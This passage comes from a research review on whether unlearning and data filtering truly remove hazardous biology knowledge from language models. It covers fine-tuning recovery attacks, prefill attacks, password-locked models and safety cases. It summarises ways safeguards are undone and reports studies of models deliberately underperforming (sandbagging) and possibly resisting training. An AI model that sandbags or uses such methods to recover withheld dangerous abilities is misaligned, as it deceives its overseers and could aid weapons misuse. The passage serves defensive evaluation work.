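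They ran a similar test on hazardous biology, using general public information for the retraining. They removed the answer options from 70 WMDP questions and had a language model grade what the unlearned models wrote. After retraining, the models gave hazardous answers again. This test is closer to the misuse that unlearning is meant to prevent, but it is weaker evidence than the book-title test that the knowledge was there all along. General biology can help a capable model work out a specific answer, so some of the recovered ability may have come from new reasoning rather than old knowledge.

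### Recovery across many methods

Che and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using five kinds of test that changed only the input and six that changed the model's activations or weights. The table gives biology accuracy for five of the methods after the most effective change to the model. The gap recovered is calculated from their figures, using an original accuracy of 70%.

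| Method | After unlearning | After the most effective change | Gap recovered | Conversation score (MT-Bench, out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 25% | 67% | 93% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 57% | 70% | 6.8 |
| ELM | 24% | 71% | 102% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 66% | 91% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 36% | 19% | 1.2 |

The other three methods lost between 84% and 88% of their effect. TAR, which trains a model to resist later tampering, held up best. But the resulting model had a conversation score of 1.2, compared with 7.8 for the original, and could barely write fluently, so TAR's resistance is of little practical use.

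Fine-tuning never took more than 16 steps or 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points.

Some of the fine-tuning used papers on the hazardous subject, so the unlearned model could have learned the answers from them. The original model's result makes that unlikely to be the main explanation. The original had answered 30% of the questions wrongly, so it had room to improve, yet the most effective change raised its accuracy by only one point. Those questions may have been harder than the rest, so testing a model that never had the knowledge would give better evidence. Still, it is hard to see why the same data would teach an unlearned model enough biology to raise its accuracy by 40 points but teach the original almost nothing.

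On 64 of the 65 unlearned models tested, fine-tuning restored at least as much accuracy as the best of the five input-based tests. If fine-tuning restores little, a developer therefore has some reason to expect that prompts won't restore much more.

### Measuring recovery as a curve

*Where, What, and How to Forget* tracked recovery over time. Its method, LOCUS, first looks for the parts of the model that hazardous answers depend on, then changes only about 1% of the parameters, avoiding directions that matter for other tasks. The researchers compared it with gradient ascent by fine-tuning both unlearned models on 100 biology questions that were not in the test. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, which originally scored 64.8%:

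| Training steps | Gradient ascent, accuracy | Gap recovered | LOCUS, accuracy | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.9% | 0% | 37.8% | 0% |
| 10 | 52.4% | 52% | 40.1% | 9% |
| 25 | 61.0% | 85% | 44.5% | 25% |
| 50 | 63.8% | 96% | 51.2% | 50% |
| 100 | 64.5% | 99% | 58.4% | 76% |

LOCUS needed about 50 steps to recover as much as gradient ascent did in 10. It also kept 95.8% of the model's general performance, compared with 87.4% for gradient ascent. Two smaller models from other developers showed the same pattern.

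LOCUS would look far more like removal in a test that stopped at 25 fine-tuning steps than in one that ran to 100. The paper claims only that the method delays recovery.

Other evidence in the paper appears to favor removal. Probes on the middle layers of the LOCUS model picked the right answer only about 31.5% of the time, close to chance, compared with about 68% for probes on models treated with other methods. Yet three quarters of the lost accuracy came back within 100 training steps. Either the probes missed knowledge that was still in the weights, as earlier probes of RMU models had, or the 100 questions taught the model something. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it didn't give the same training to a model without the knowledge. Some teaching is plausible, since Deeb and Roger found overlap between WMDP questions.

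### Models with a known hidden ability

Researchers can test how often fine-tuning reveals an existing ability by hiding one on purpose. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The models' scores with the password show what they can do. The researchers then fine-tuned the models without the password and measured how much of that performance returned.

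They say that a model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers on typical examples of a task. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would get it to do so, provided that the prompt doesn't supply the capability itself, as a French–English dictionary would in a translation test. A password-locked model possesses a capability that it doesn't normally exhibit.

For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving math problems, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. On a third kind of task, explaining the mistake in a piece of code, performance never fully recovered with the standard demonstrations. It did recover fully with demonstrations from the strong model that the locked model had learned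 to imitate, so the ability was there, but the standard demonstrations were a poor match for it.

Training on one subject also brought back ability in others, even when each subject had its own password. This supports the assumption behind Deeb and Roger's design that retraining on some hidden facts can bring back others. But training on subjects outside the locked set did not work well.

Later studies had mixed results with fine-tuning. Le and colleagues tested 11 password-locked models with up to 32 billion parameters and found fine-tuning the most reliable of the methods that change weights. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports much worse results on two locked versions of Mistral. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning reached average accuracies of 39.2% and 21.5%, while the best other methods reached 58.4%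 and 52.7%. The fine-tuning results also varied widely over five runs, so a single failed run would have been especially poor evidence that the ability was gone.

Password locks may be easier to undo than other ways of hiding an ability. In a small experiment with a simple task, Greenblatt and colleagues found that unlocking models trained with a lock from the start took two to four times as much data as unlocking models that acquired the lock through later fine-tuning. The evidence on circuit breakers is mixed. When Le and colleagues added rerouting to a password lock, none of the fixed changes to activations that they tested restored coherent writing. In the tests on Mistral, however, the better kind of fine-tuning reached higher accuracy on two versions with circuit breakers (58.4% and 34.0%) than on the password-locked ones.

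Fine-tuning can also wrongly suggest that a model was hiding an ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a contest in which one team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and another team tried to identify them. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored full performance in every underperforming model, but it sometimes improved the other models too. Even with fine-tuning allowed, the second team classified only two of the five models correctly.

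Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning to remove deliberate underperformance, but not to prove that a model was underperforming. A developer can measure the most a model can do without knowing why its score rose after fine-tuning, but needs to know why in order to tell whether unlearning removed an ability.

### Controls for a convincing study

A study that claims to distinguish suppression from removal needs several controls, because each guards against a different mistake.

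The test should use held-out facts that the retraining data neither contains nor implies. Phi-1.5's improvement on TOFU shows that choosing these facts carefully is not enough. A researcher can check whether the retraining itself teaches the facts by giving the same retraining to a model that never knew them, as Deeb and Roger did with the birthdays.

Some of the retraining should use unrelated data, such as arithmetic problems or general encyclopedia text. If the ability returns, it is then very hard to argue that the retraining taught it. If it doesn't return, that is much weaker evidence that the ability was gone, because training on other tasks failed to restore abilities that Taylor and colleagues knew were there. A study therefore needs related data as well, so that it is less likely to miss a hidden ability.

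The most important control is a model that never had the knowledge but is otherwise as similar as possible. Without it, a researcher can't estimate how often retraining would produce the same result by teaching the knowledge from scratch. Such a model is easy to make for invented facts but expensive for knowledge from pretraining, because someone has to train another model from the beginning on data with that knowledge filtered out.

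The matched model also gives meaning to the relearning cost. Let C(a) be the number of training steps a model needs to reach accuracy a. The useful quantity is

C(a) for the unlearned model / C(a) for the model that never had the knowledge

Removal would give a ratio near 1, while a ratio near 0 means that most of the ability survived. LOCUS took about 50 steps to reach 51%. If a matched model needed 60 steps to get there, the ratio would be 0.83, which is close to removal. If it needed 5,000, the ratio would be 0.01. Researchers should compare the whole curve, because two methods can look similar at one accuracy and very different at another.

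Deeb and Roger also object to treating slow relearning as evidence that knowledge was removed, because some methods deliberately slow fine-tuning and could leave the knowledge in place. They tested one of these methods, RepNoise, and after trying a wider range of training settings they recovered about as much accuracy as fine-tuning the original model gave. Slow relearning is therefore convincing evidence only if it stays slow under several kinds of training.

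Finally, the study should score free text as well as answer letters, and check whether the explanations are correct and useful. It should score the matched model and the original the same way, because even the original Llama sometimes explained a correct choice poorly.

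## Can the ability be removed, or kept from forming?

Researchers have come close to eliminating an ability in small models, either by rebuilding much of the model or by preventing the ability from forming. Both approaches take more work than adjusting a finished model. Neither keeps the ability out permanently, because further training can teach it and a prompt can supply the missing information.

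### Hardening finished weights

Some earlier work tried to protect existing weights. In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates attackers who fine-tune the model, then adjusts the weights so the simulated attacks achieve less. One such method, TAR, held up best in Che and colleagues' comparison but left the model barely fluent.

The measured protection also depends on how hard the tester tries to undo it. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) cites evidence that stronger fine-tuning makes such methods substantially less durable than reported. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because they considered it expensive and delicate to run. They suspect that the field has struggled partly because training after pretraining seldom changes a model's knowledge deeply enough.

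### Training a new model on an unlearned one

In their experiment with English and Korean, Lee and colleagues trained a second student, starting from random weights, to imitate the English-only oracle. It matched the oracle as closely as the bilingual student had. The bilingual student relearned Korean quickly, but the new one learned it about as slowly as the oracle did.

The two students gave nearly the same outputs, so the difference must have come from their starting weights. The bilingual student already had weights that could process Korean, and it could match the oracle by changing how it used them. The fresh student had to learn everything from the oracle's predictions. Its training text included Korean, but the oracle's predictions for the Korean text reflected no knowledge of Korean, so copying them taught the student very little of the language.

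Developers don't usually have an oracle, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model as the teacher instead and trained a fresh student model to reproduce its outputs, a process known as distillation. They made the teachers using gradient difference, RMU, or MaxEnt, which makes a model's predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible. The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

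The student's resistance seems to depend on how well the teacher unlearned. In the arithmetic experiment, the RMU teacher still got 6.8% of multiplication and division problems right, and only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems it was supposed to keep solving. The MaxEnt teacher scored 1.3% and 80%, and its student was more resistant.

A fresh student needs a whole new training run. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it:

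θ_damaged = (1 − α)θ + αβN

Here θ is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise, α sets how much of each weight to discard, and β sets the size of the noise. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.1, each weight keeps 40% of its value and gains a little noise. If both are 1, none of the unlearned model's weights are left. Distillation then trains the damaged model to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs, usually until it recovers at least 95% of that model's performance on the retain set.

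Discarding more of the old weights made relearning slower but the repair longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model as resistant to relearning as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute. Filtering requires a label for every document, while UNDO needed labels for only 0.01% of the data because its distillation step uses unlabeled text. Many developers already distill large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, so unlearning beforehand would add little computation for them.

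Those results come from small models trained for the purpose; the language models had 100 million parameters. The evidence is weaker for Gemma-2-2B on the WMDP questions. UNDO slowed relearning, but the model's MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and usefulness. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too little, since they distilled on text equal to only 0.015% of Gemma's pretraining data.

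### Withholding the material

A developer who knows in advance which ability to exclude can filter the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues did this for hazardous biology, training models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their filter checked each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms. Documents with at least two matches went to a small classifier, which determined whether to drop them. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and dropped every document with at least two matches, about 8% of the pretraining set.

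Many WMDP questions are easy to guess. Choosing the longest answer gives 46% accuracy, and three other models could answer about a third of the questions from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the filtered models scored 33.9% and 34.7%, compared with 25% for random guessing. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues found no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

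They then fine-tuned the models on scientific papers about the hazardous subject. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, as measured by their accuracy on the questions. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breakers, but it did not improve the filtered models' scores, as one would expect if they had no hidden knowledge for unrelated training to reveal.

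Filtering failed when the prompt contained the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and supplied the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well, as did the unfiltered model. Even with circuit breakers added, no model resisted fine-tuning combined with a supplied abstract.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment at Anthropic. Filtering information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the pretraining data reduced accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, relative to a baseline of random guessing, and preserved useful abilities.

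Filtering out whole documents is imprecise, because a page about something else may contain one paragraph on the unwanted subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained a classifier to pick out individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

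Any filter will miss some material. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) address this with gradient masking, which confines what a model learns about a subject to weights that the developer can delete. They reserved a small share of each layer for biology. Text labeled as biology could update only the reserved weights, and the model trained on some of the other text with those weights switched off. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. In a related experiment with two languages, unlabeled text in the unwanted language also mainly updated the reserved weights, so deleting them removed much of what the model had learned from text the labels missed.

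Shilov and colleagues tested gradient masking on a model with 254 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to match an ordinary model at predicting biology articles. Models trained on filtered data needed 85 to 92 million, and a model treated with RMU needed 13 million. If the filtered models stand in for one that never had the knowledge, the gradient-masked model needed about as much data to relearn biology as a model learning it for the first time, and the RMU model needed about 15% as much. By this measure, gradient masking came very close to removing the ability, though the model was small and was judged only by how well it predicts text.

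### Training against the subject from the start

Filtering out hazardous material leaves a model ignorant of it but does not stop the model from learning it later. O'Brien and colleagues tried to go further by adding documents with false biology to the training data. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on questions about hazardous biology, perhaps because the false documents made them familiar with the vocabulary.

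Glarou and Jaggi had more success with DETER, which uses some of the filtered-out documents as negative examples during pretraining. They trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters, again using medicine as the stand-in. They ranked educational web pages by medical content with a classifier, then removed the highest-ranked pages until they had cut 20% of the tokens. They used the most medical of the removed pages, which made up 5% of all tokens, as the negative examples.

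Every 50 steps, they interrupted ordinary training for one step of gradient ascent on those pages. In simplified form, that step is

θ_new = θ + cη∇L(medical text)

where η is the current learning rate, c is the strength of the suppression and L is the loss. Ordinary training would subtract the gradient term instead of adding it.

Glarou and Jaggi suggest that the method may work because the ordinary training steps between gradient ascent steps keep repairing the damage to general ability but do little to restore medical ability, since the filter has removed most medical pages. At 113 million parameters, gradient ascent also gave a better balance of resistance and general performance than six more complex objectives.

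To measure resistance, they fine-tuned each model on papers from PubMed, a database of medical research, and counted the tokens it needed to predict other PubMed papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size:

| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
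| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

At the largest size, DETER needed about 20 times as many tokens as filtering alone. RMU added little, even though Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a model that already had the filtering.

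The timing of the suppression seems to matter a great deal. After gradient ascent on the finished 521-million-parameter model, with the same medical pages and an added penalty to protect its other abilities, relearning took only 1.06 times as much training as it did after filtering. After gradient ascent during pretraining, relearning took 13.5 times as much. Starting the suppression 60% of the way through pretraining raised this to 16 times, but did more damage to the model's ability in biology.

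A high loss before fine-tuning was a poor guide to how well a model would resist it. Training software keeps a running record of past gradients, which shapes each new update, and Glarou and Jaggi kept separate records for ordinary training and suppression. When they used a single shared record in smaller models, the loss on medical text rose far higher by the end of pretraining, but nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. The shared record also did much more damage to performance on biology.

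A filtered model is roughly like one that never learned medicine. Relearning medicine takes a DETER model 20 times as much training as a filtered one, which is more than removal alone would explain, so DETER must be adding some obstacle to learning. Part of the obstacle may be that the DETER model starts further behind. Before fine-tuning, the largest DETER model's loss on PubMed was 8.04 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.21 for filtering. Glarou and Jaggi leave open whether their models contain less medical knowledge than filtered ones or only organize it differently, and slow relearning alone can't show which, as Deeb and Roger warned.

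### Why the figures for filtering differ so much

The filtered models seem far more durable in some of these studies than in others:

| Study | Model size (parameters) | What the test measured | Result for filtered models |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Accuracy on hazardous biology questions | Resistant for up to about 300 million tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Return to the unfiltered model's loss on Wikipedia biology | 85 to 92 million tokens |
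| Glarou and Jaggi | 1,030 million | Return to the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed | 0.10 million tokens |

Much of the difference probably comes from the unfiltered model that each test used as its reference. In Shilov and colleagues' test, the unfiltered model had trained on about 137 million tokens of biology articles from the same encyclopedia (3.7% of 3.7 billion), and a filtered model had to make up for all of that. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages, so it had no special familiarity with the style of PubMed papers. The filtered model started only slightly behind it and could catch up largely by learning that style.

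Results on medical questions support this explanation. Before fine-tuning, the filtered 521-million-parameter model's loss on the correct answers was 1.37 above the unfiltered model's. When the filtered model caught up on PubMed text, the gap was 1.54, so it had regained no measurable ability to answer. The DETER model's gap was still 2.32 when it caught up on PubMed. The token counts in Glarou and Jaggi's study are therefore a fair way to compare methods, but they don't show how much training a model would need to regain medical competence.

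Model size and the strength of the attack may matter too. O'Brien and colleagues' models were several times larger than Glarou and Jaggi's and had trained on far more text, so the filtered models had more knowledge to recover to match the unfiltered one. Glarou and Jaggi searched for the fastest way to fine-tune each model. O'Brien and colleagues also tuned their attacks, but acknowledge that other attacks might recover more. No one has run both kinds of test on the same models, so how much each difference contributes is unknown.

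### How cheaply can someone add the ability?

Even the highest cost in DETER is small in absolute terms. The 2.09 million tokens are roughly 1.5 million words, or 0.010% of the text used to pretrain the model. Glarou and Jaggi say themselves that these budgets are small, and that their aim is to raise the cost of learning the subject, since they can't prevent it. The cost did rise with model size, from 0.39 million tokens to 2.09 million, but the larger models also had more pretraining. As a share of pretraining, it fell from about 0.017% to 0.010%. (The largest model had weaker suppression, which may account for some of the fall.)

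DETER's lead over other methods also narrowed with more training. After training on about 16 million tokens of PubMed, the largest DETER model still did worse on medical questions than the one with document filtering, but about as well as the one with token filtering.

O'Brien and colleagues make a similar concession about their 300 million tokens. Anyone able to fine-tune a model for 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more. They think the harder part may be finding good training material, and note that building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. Finding material could be a serious obstacle for weapons research that few people have written down, but it is hardly one for medicine, where PubMed already has far more text than an attacker would need.

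An ability that is absent from a model's weights may still be easy to add. If the weights are public, the ability's absence helps by forcing an attacker to gather data and train the model on it, when a few prompts or a round of unrelated fine-tuning might otherwise have been enough.

### Costs and limits

Developers have to choose the methods that work best during pretraining before they train a model, and they would have to retrain a current model to apply them. O'Brien and colleagues did all their pretraining under a computing contract worth $476,000, for models far smaller than today's leading ones. If a developer is already committed to a new training run, the added overhead is modest. DETER requires about 2% more computing and extra memory, and gradient masking slows the learning of general knowledge by 5% to 6%.

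Filtering training data also removes some useful knowledge. In one test, O'Brien and colleagues' list of terms caught 98% of the relevant documents, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were relevant. Rathi and Radford found that token filtering made their model slightly worse at biology but did not affect subjects further from medicine. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, the loss on biology answers rose by 0.44 with document filtering, 0.59 with DETER and 1.01 with token filtering. A small rise may be unavoidable because medicine and biology overlap heavily.

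Rathi and Radford also tested whether it is harder to teach a model to refuse questions about a subject it doesn't know. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model that had never seen medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered one, with no notable rise in other refusals. It probably learned to refuse whatever looked unfamiliar. The model with document filtering did badly at the task and refused many ordinary requests. Filtered models also had more trouble telling one branch of medicine from another, so filtering would not help a developer who wanted to block only some parts of a withheld subject.

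A capable model may also work out what the filter withheld. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reports that OpenAI filtered its open-weight model's pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Yet in Struppek and colleagues' prefill tests, mostly about weapons of this general kind, gpt-oss-120b still gave substantial help on most requests. Helpfulness scores can't show whether the filter missed material or the model put together plausible answers from general chemistry and biology.

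OpenAI seems to have had less encouraging results with filtering than the published studies. O'Brien, in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, finds these negative results hard to reconcile with the positive ones from his team and from Anthropic, and calls for more public research. Filtering could become less useful as models improve if larger models are better at inferring what is missing. Rathi and Radford found that filtering worked better as models grew, up to 1.8 billion parameters, but they measured how well models predict medical text, and such small models can do little of the reasoning needed to infer what is missing.

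The ability to use supplied text helps legitimate users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model without hazardous knowledge and connect it to a restricted database for people it trusts. Gradient masking is another option, because the developer can get both a full model and a limited one from a single training run by deleting the reserved weights to make the limited version.

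Filtering training data seems to work much better for removing facts than tendencies. Two other groups filtered out toxic and other harmful text, and after safety training their models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a few documents, but not for a general tendency to be abusive or comply with harmful requests. An agent's willingness to continue sabotage is probably such a tendency, because continuing what the transcript already shows requires no rare knowledge.

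## What safety claims does each kind of evidence support?

A developer who calls a model safe from some misuse could mean that the model declines harmful requests, that the system around it blocks them, or that the model is unable to carry them out. A low attack success rate in ordinary testing is consistent with all three claims, but they fail under different conditions, so the developer has to test each one under the conditions that could make it false.

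### The arguments behind the claims

In several industries, companies justify risky products with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in the setting where people will use it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to AI catastrophes and sorts the possible arguments by what they rely on.

"The model declines" is a trustworthiness argument, which accepts that the model could do harm but holds that it consistently behaves as intended. "The system blocks" is a control argument, which holds that the model can't cause harm given measures such as filters and monitoring. "The model cannot" is an inability argument. It is the most demanding, because it has to hold in any realistic setting, even if the developer has published the weights and nothing restricts their use. (A fourth category, deference, relies on the judgment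 of trusted AI advisers and has little to do with gates or removal.)

Trustworthiness and control arguments both assume that the weights are secure. Clymer and colleagues classify unlearning as a control argument rather than an inability argument, and expect the developer to keep checking that the model has not reacquired the knowledge. The recovery studies support that classification, since most unlearned models regain much of their accuracy when someone else trains them.

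A trustworthiness argument is based on how a model behaves in tests, so it weakens when real use differs from the tests. Anthropic ran a small pilot in which Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its graphical interface. An automated auditor found kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text conversations, including help with making a chemical weapon. Anthropic concluded that its standard training is probably less effective in that setting.

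Tests can also miss rare failures, which were a problem in the sabotage tests too. If a model gives no harmful answers to a thousand test requests, its true rate of harmful answers could still be about 0.3%, or 3,000 in a million requests. This estimate also assumes that real requests resemble the tested ones, but attackers look for requests that the tests missed.

A control argument depends on the whole system. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, comes with classifiers for cybersecurity and biology, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. When a classifier declines a request, the reply includes a label for the policy area, which helps a tester count classifier blocks separately from the model's own refusals.

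### What a claim of inability requires

To argue for inability, testers first list ways someone could use the unrestricted model to cause the harm. Trying these out would be dangerous, so they design proxy tasks, safer tasks that the model should manage if it could carry out the real plan. One example from Clymer and colleagues is correctly answering more than half of a set of questions about bioweapon development. If the model fails the proxy tasks even after being fine-tuned on them, it probably couldn't carry out the plan either.

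This reasoning assumes that fine-tuning will bring out any ability the model has. Clymer and colleagues warn that it might not, because the demonstrations might use a different approach from the one the model could manage, there might be too few of them, or the training run might go badly. A sufficiently advanced model might also resist the training deliberately. Greenblatt and colleagues ran into the first two problems in their password-lock experiments, with abilities the models were known to have.

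The model must also stay incapable while people use and modify it, and the testers must be about as inventive as real attackers. Neither is easy to establish, so Clymer and colleagues recommend leaving a margin of safety by showing that the model fails at much easier versions of the task. Modest improvements in tools or training would then be unlikely to make it dangerous.

A claim that a model is unable to do something is, in one respect, easier to test than a claim that the ability was removed. If a little retraining produces the behavior, a test of removal needs controls to tell whether the retraining revealed an old ability or taught a new one. The claim of inability is false either way, because an attacker who can retrain the model this easily ends up with a dangerous model. A model trained on filtered data can therefore fail a test of inability even if it lacked the knowledge entirely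 before retraining.

Clymer and colleagues expect inability arguments to stop working as models improve, since a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities. This has already begun. Anthropic could easily rule out a higher tier of risk from automated AI research for models that scored below certain benchmark thresholds, but by February 2026 Opus 4.6 had roughly reached those thresholds. Anthropic still ruled out that tier, but relied mainly on qualitative impressions and an employee survey. In cybersecurity, Mythos 5 writes working exploits too often for a claim of inability to remain plausible, so the case for releasing Fable 5 depends on its filters.

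### Claims by level of access

What a gate can support depends on what the user can do with the model:

| Access | What a gate can support | Test needed | Result that would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | The model declines, or the system blocks | Attacks that adapt to the safeguards, over one or more turns, with a stated amount of effort | A repeatable way to get harmful answers through ordinary messages |
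| Interface that accepts prefills | The same claims, if the safeguards also act after an answer has begun | Prefills of several lengths and inserted earlier turns, with any filters on | Harmful answers above the stated rate once the answer has begun |
| Fine-tuning service | Mainly that the system blocks, by checking the training data and the trained model's answers | Training through the service on harmful and harmless data, then the tests above | A customer's version that gives harmful answers the checks miss |
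| Full weights, released or stolen | Neither claim, so only inability would protect | Fine-tuning and changes to activations, with the assumed attacker's budget, scored on written answers | Performance on the proxy tasks above the stated limit |

Someone with the weights can do everything that the other kinds of access allow, and more, so evidence from a chat interface doesn't support safety claims about wider access. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusals would have supported a modest safety claim about plain requests, but the same claim about prefills would have been false.

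Passing a prefill test can also be misleading, since a model may stop only because it detects that it didn't write the inserted text. A fine-tuning service is harder to protect than a chat interface, but the provider can limit how training changes the start of an answer, as Qi and colleagues did, and can filter the customized model's output.

A developer who offers only chat access must still consider that someone could steal the model's weights. It can either measure what a thief could do with them or argue that its security makes theft unlikely. If it claims the model is unable to do something, it must run the tests for full access to the weights either way, because that claim is supposed to hold without any restrictions.

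### Closing the prefill route

Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended that customers write the start of the model's reply themselves to set the format of an answer, skip introductions and keep a role-play character consistent. From the Claude 4.6 models on, a request that ends with a prefilled reply returns an error.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* attributes the change to newer models following instructions well enough that most customers can manage without prefills. The system card for Opus 4.6 adds that prefilling had been "a significant avenue for misuse in prior models".

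Withdrawing the prefill feature supports the claim that the system blocks prefilling, but doesn't show that the model itself would resist a prefill. Anthropic's automated auditor can still supply unfinished turns to Opus 4.6, but Anthropic tells the grading model that the resulting behavior is not an opportunity for real misuse, so it should not count toward many of the scores. That is reasonable for judging the hosted service, but the scores then provide little evidence about what someone who stole the weights could do, since they could prefill freely.

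The route is also only partly closed, because customers can still insert complete false turns earlier in a conversation, and older Claude models that are still available accept unfinished ones.

### Measuring ability with the gates off

Developers often test for dangerous abilities using versions of a model with few or no safeguards. While training Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several snapshots with broad safety training, several helpful-only snapshots and the final release candidate. Its assessment counted scores from any of these, not just the final candidate.

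Counting the best scores across training snapshots also guards against underestimates caused by something other than refusals. Anthropic noticed modest, unexplained drops on two weapons-related tests over the course of training. It doesn't believe the model was deliberately underperforming, but testing only the final snapshot would have given a lower estimate whatever the cause.

Companies use these tests in policies with thresholds based on what a model can do, not how often it refuses. Anthropic uses them to set the level of protection under its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology under its Preparedness Framework if the model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. A model that always refuses could still meet that definition.

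### Training an open model toward misuse

OpenAI could not rely on gates to protect gpt-oss, because anyone can download its weights. Before its release in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained the larger version toward misuse and reported the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They note that developers of other open models had estimated possible harm from how often the released model refused, even though an attacker could retrain it.

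The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. Further training reduced refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero while preserving general ability. The researchers then trained the model to perform as well as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity.

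One test asked for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. Human experts scored about 20%, while the released model scored zero because it refused. After the training, the model scored above the experts, so its earlier zero had measured refusal rather than ability. However, the model remained below the expert level at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill.

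In cybersecurity, the original model never refused the test tasks, so refusal could not explain its low scores. Training improved its results on professional-level hacking competitions, but the gain was within the margin of error. No version completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the competition problems. That many attempts might be practical for a well-funded attacker searching open-source code, but would probably deter one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

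OpenAI made a comparative claim about gpt-oss and did not claim that the model was incapable of helping with misuse. On OpenAI's own tests, a retrained version of gpt-oss did worse overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the "High" threshold, and was at most slightly ahead of existing open models in biology. On tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than the open model DeepSeek-R1 with web browsing. Struppek and colleagues later used prefills to get harmful answers from gpt-oss, but that doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim, which didn't depend on refusals.

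The reliability of the comparison depends on how hard the researchers tried to bring out each model's capabilities. They did not retrain the other open models, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them. They may also have underestimated gpt-oss, because they had little training data and gave it only simple tools.

The strength of evidence for inability also depends on the kind of training. Clymer and colleagues regard supervised training on demonstrations as the best test of inability. They consider failure after reinforcement learning weaker evidence, because reinforcement learning rewards good attempts but doesn't show the model how to make them. Wallace and colleagues relied mainly on reinforcement learning but also tried supervised training in cybersecurity, where it added no more than four percentage points. Their evidence of a real limit is therefore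 stronger in cybersecurity than in biology.

They also did not put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data, an obvious step for an attacker to try. They have some evidence that more biology data would not have helped much. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, yet the two models did about equally well on biology once refusals were trained away in both. But halving a dataset is much milder than the filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tested, so the result is weak evidence about whether thorough filtering works.

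Even with more testing, a comparative claim can miss risk that builds up gradually. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level without any single release standing out. They therefore recommend considering absolute risk as well.

### What the EU code asks for

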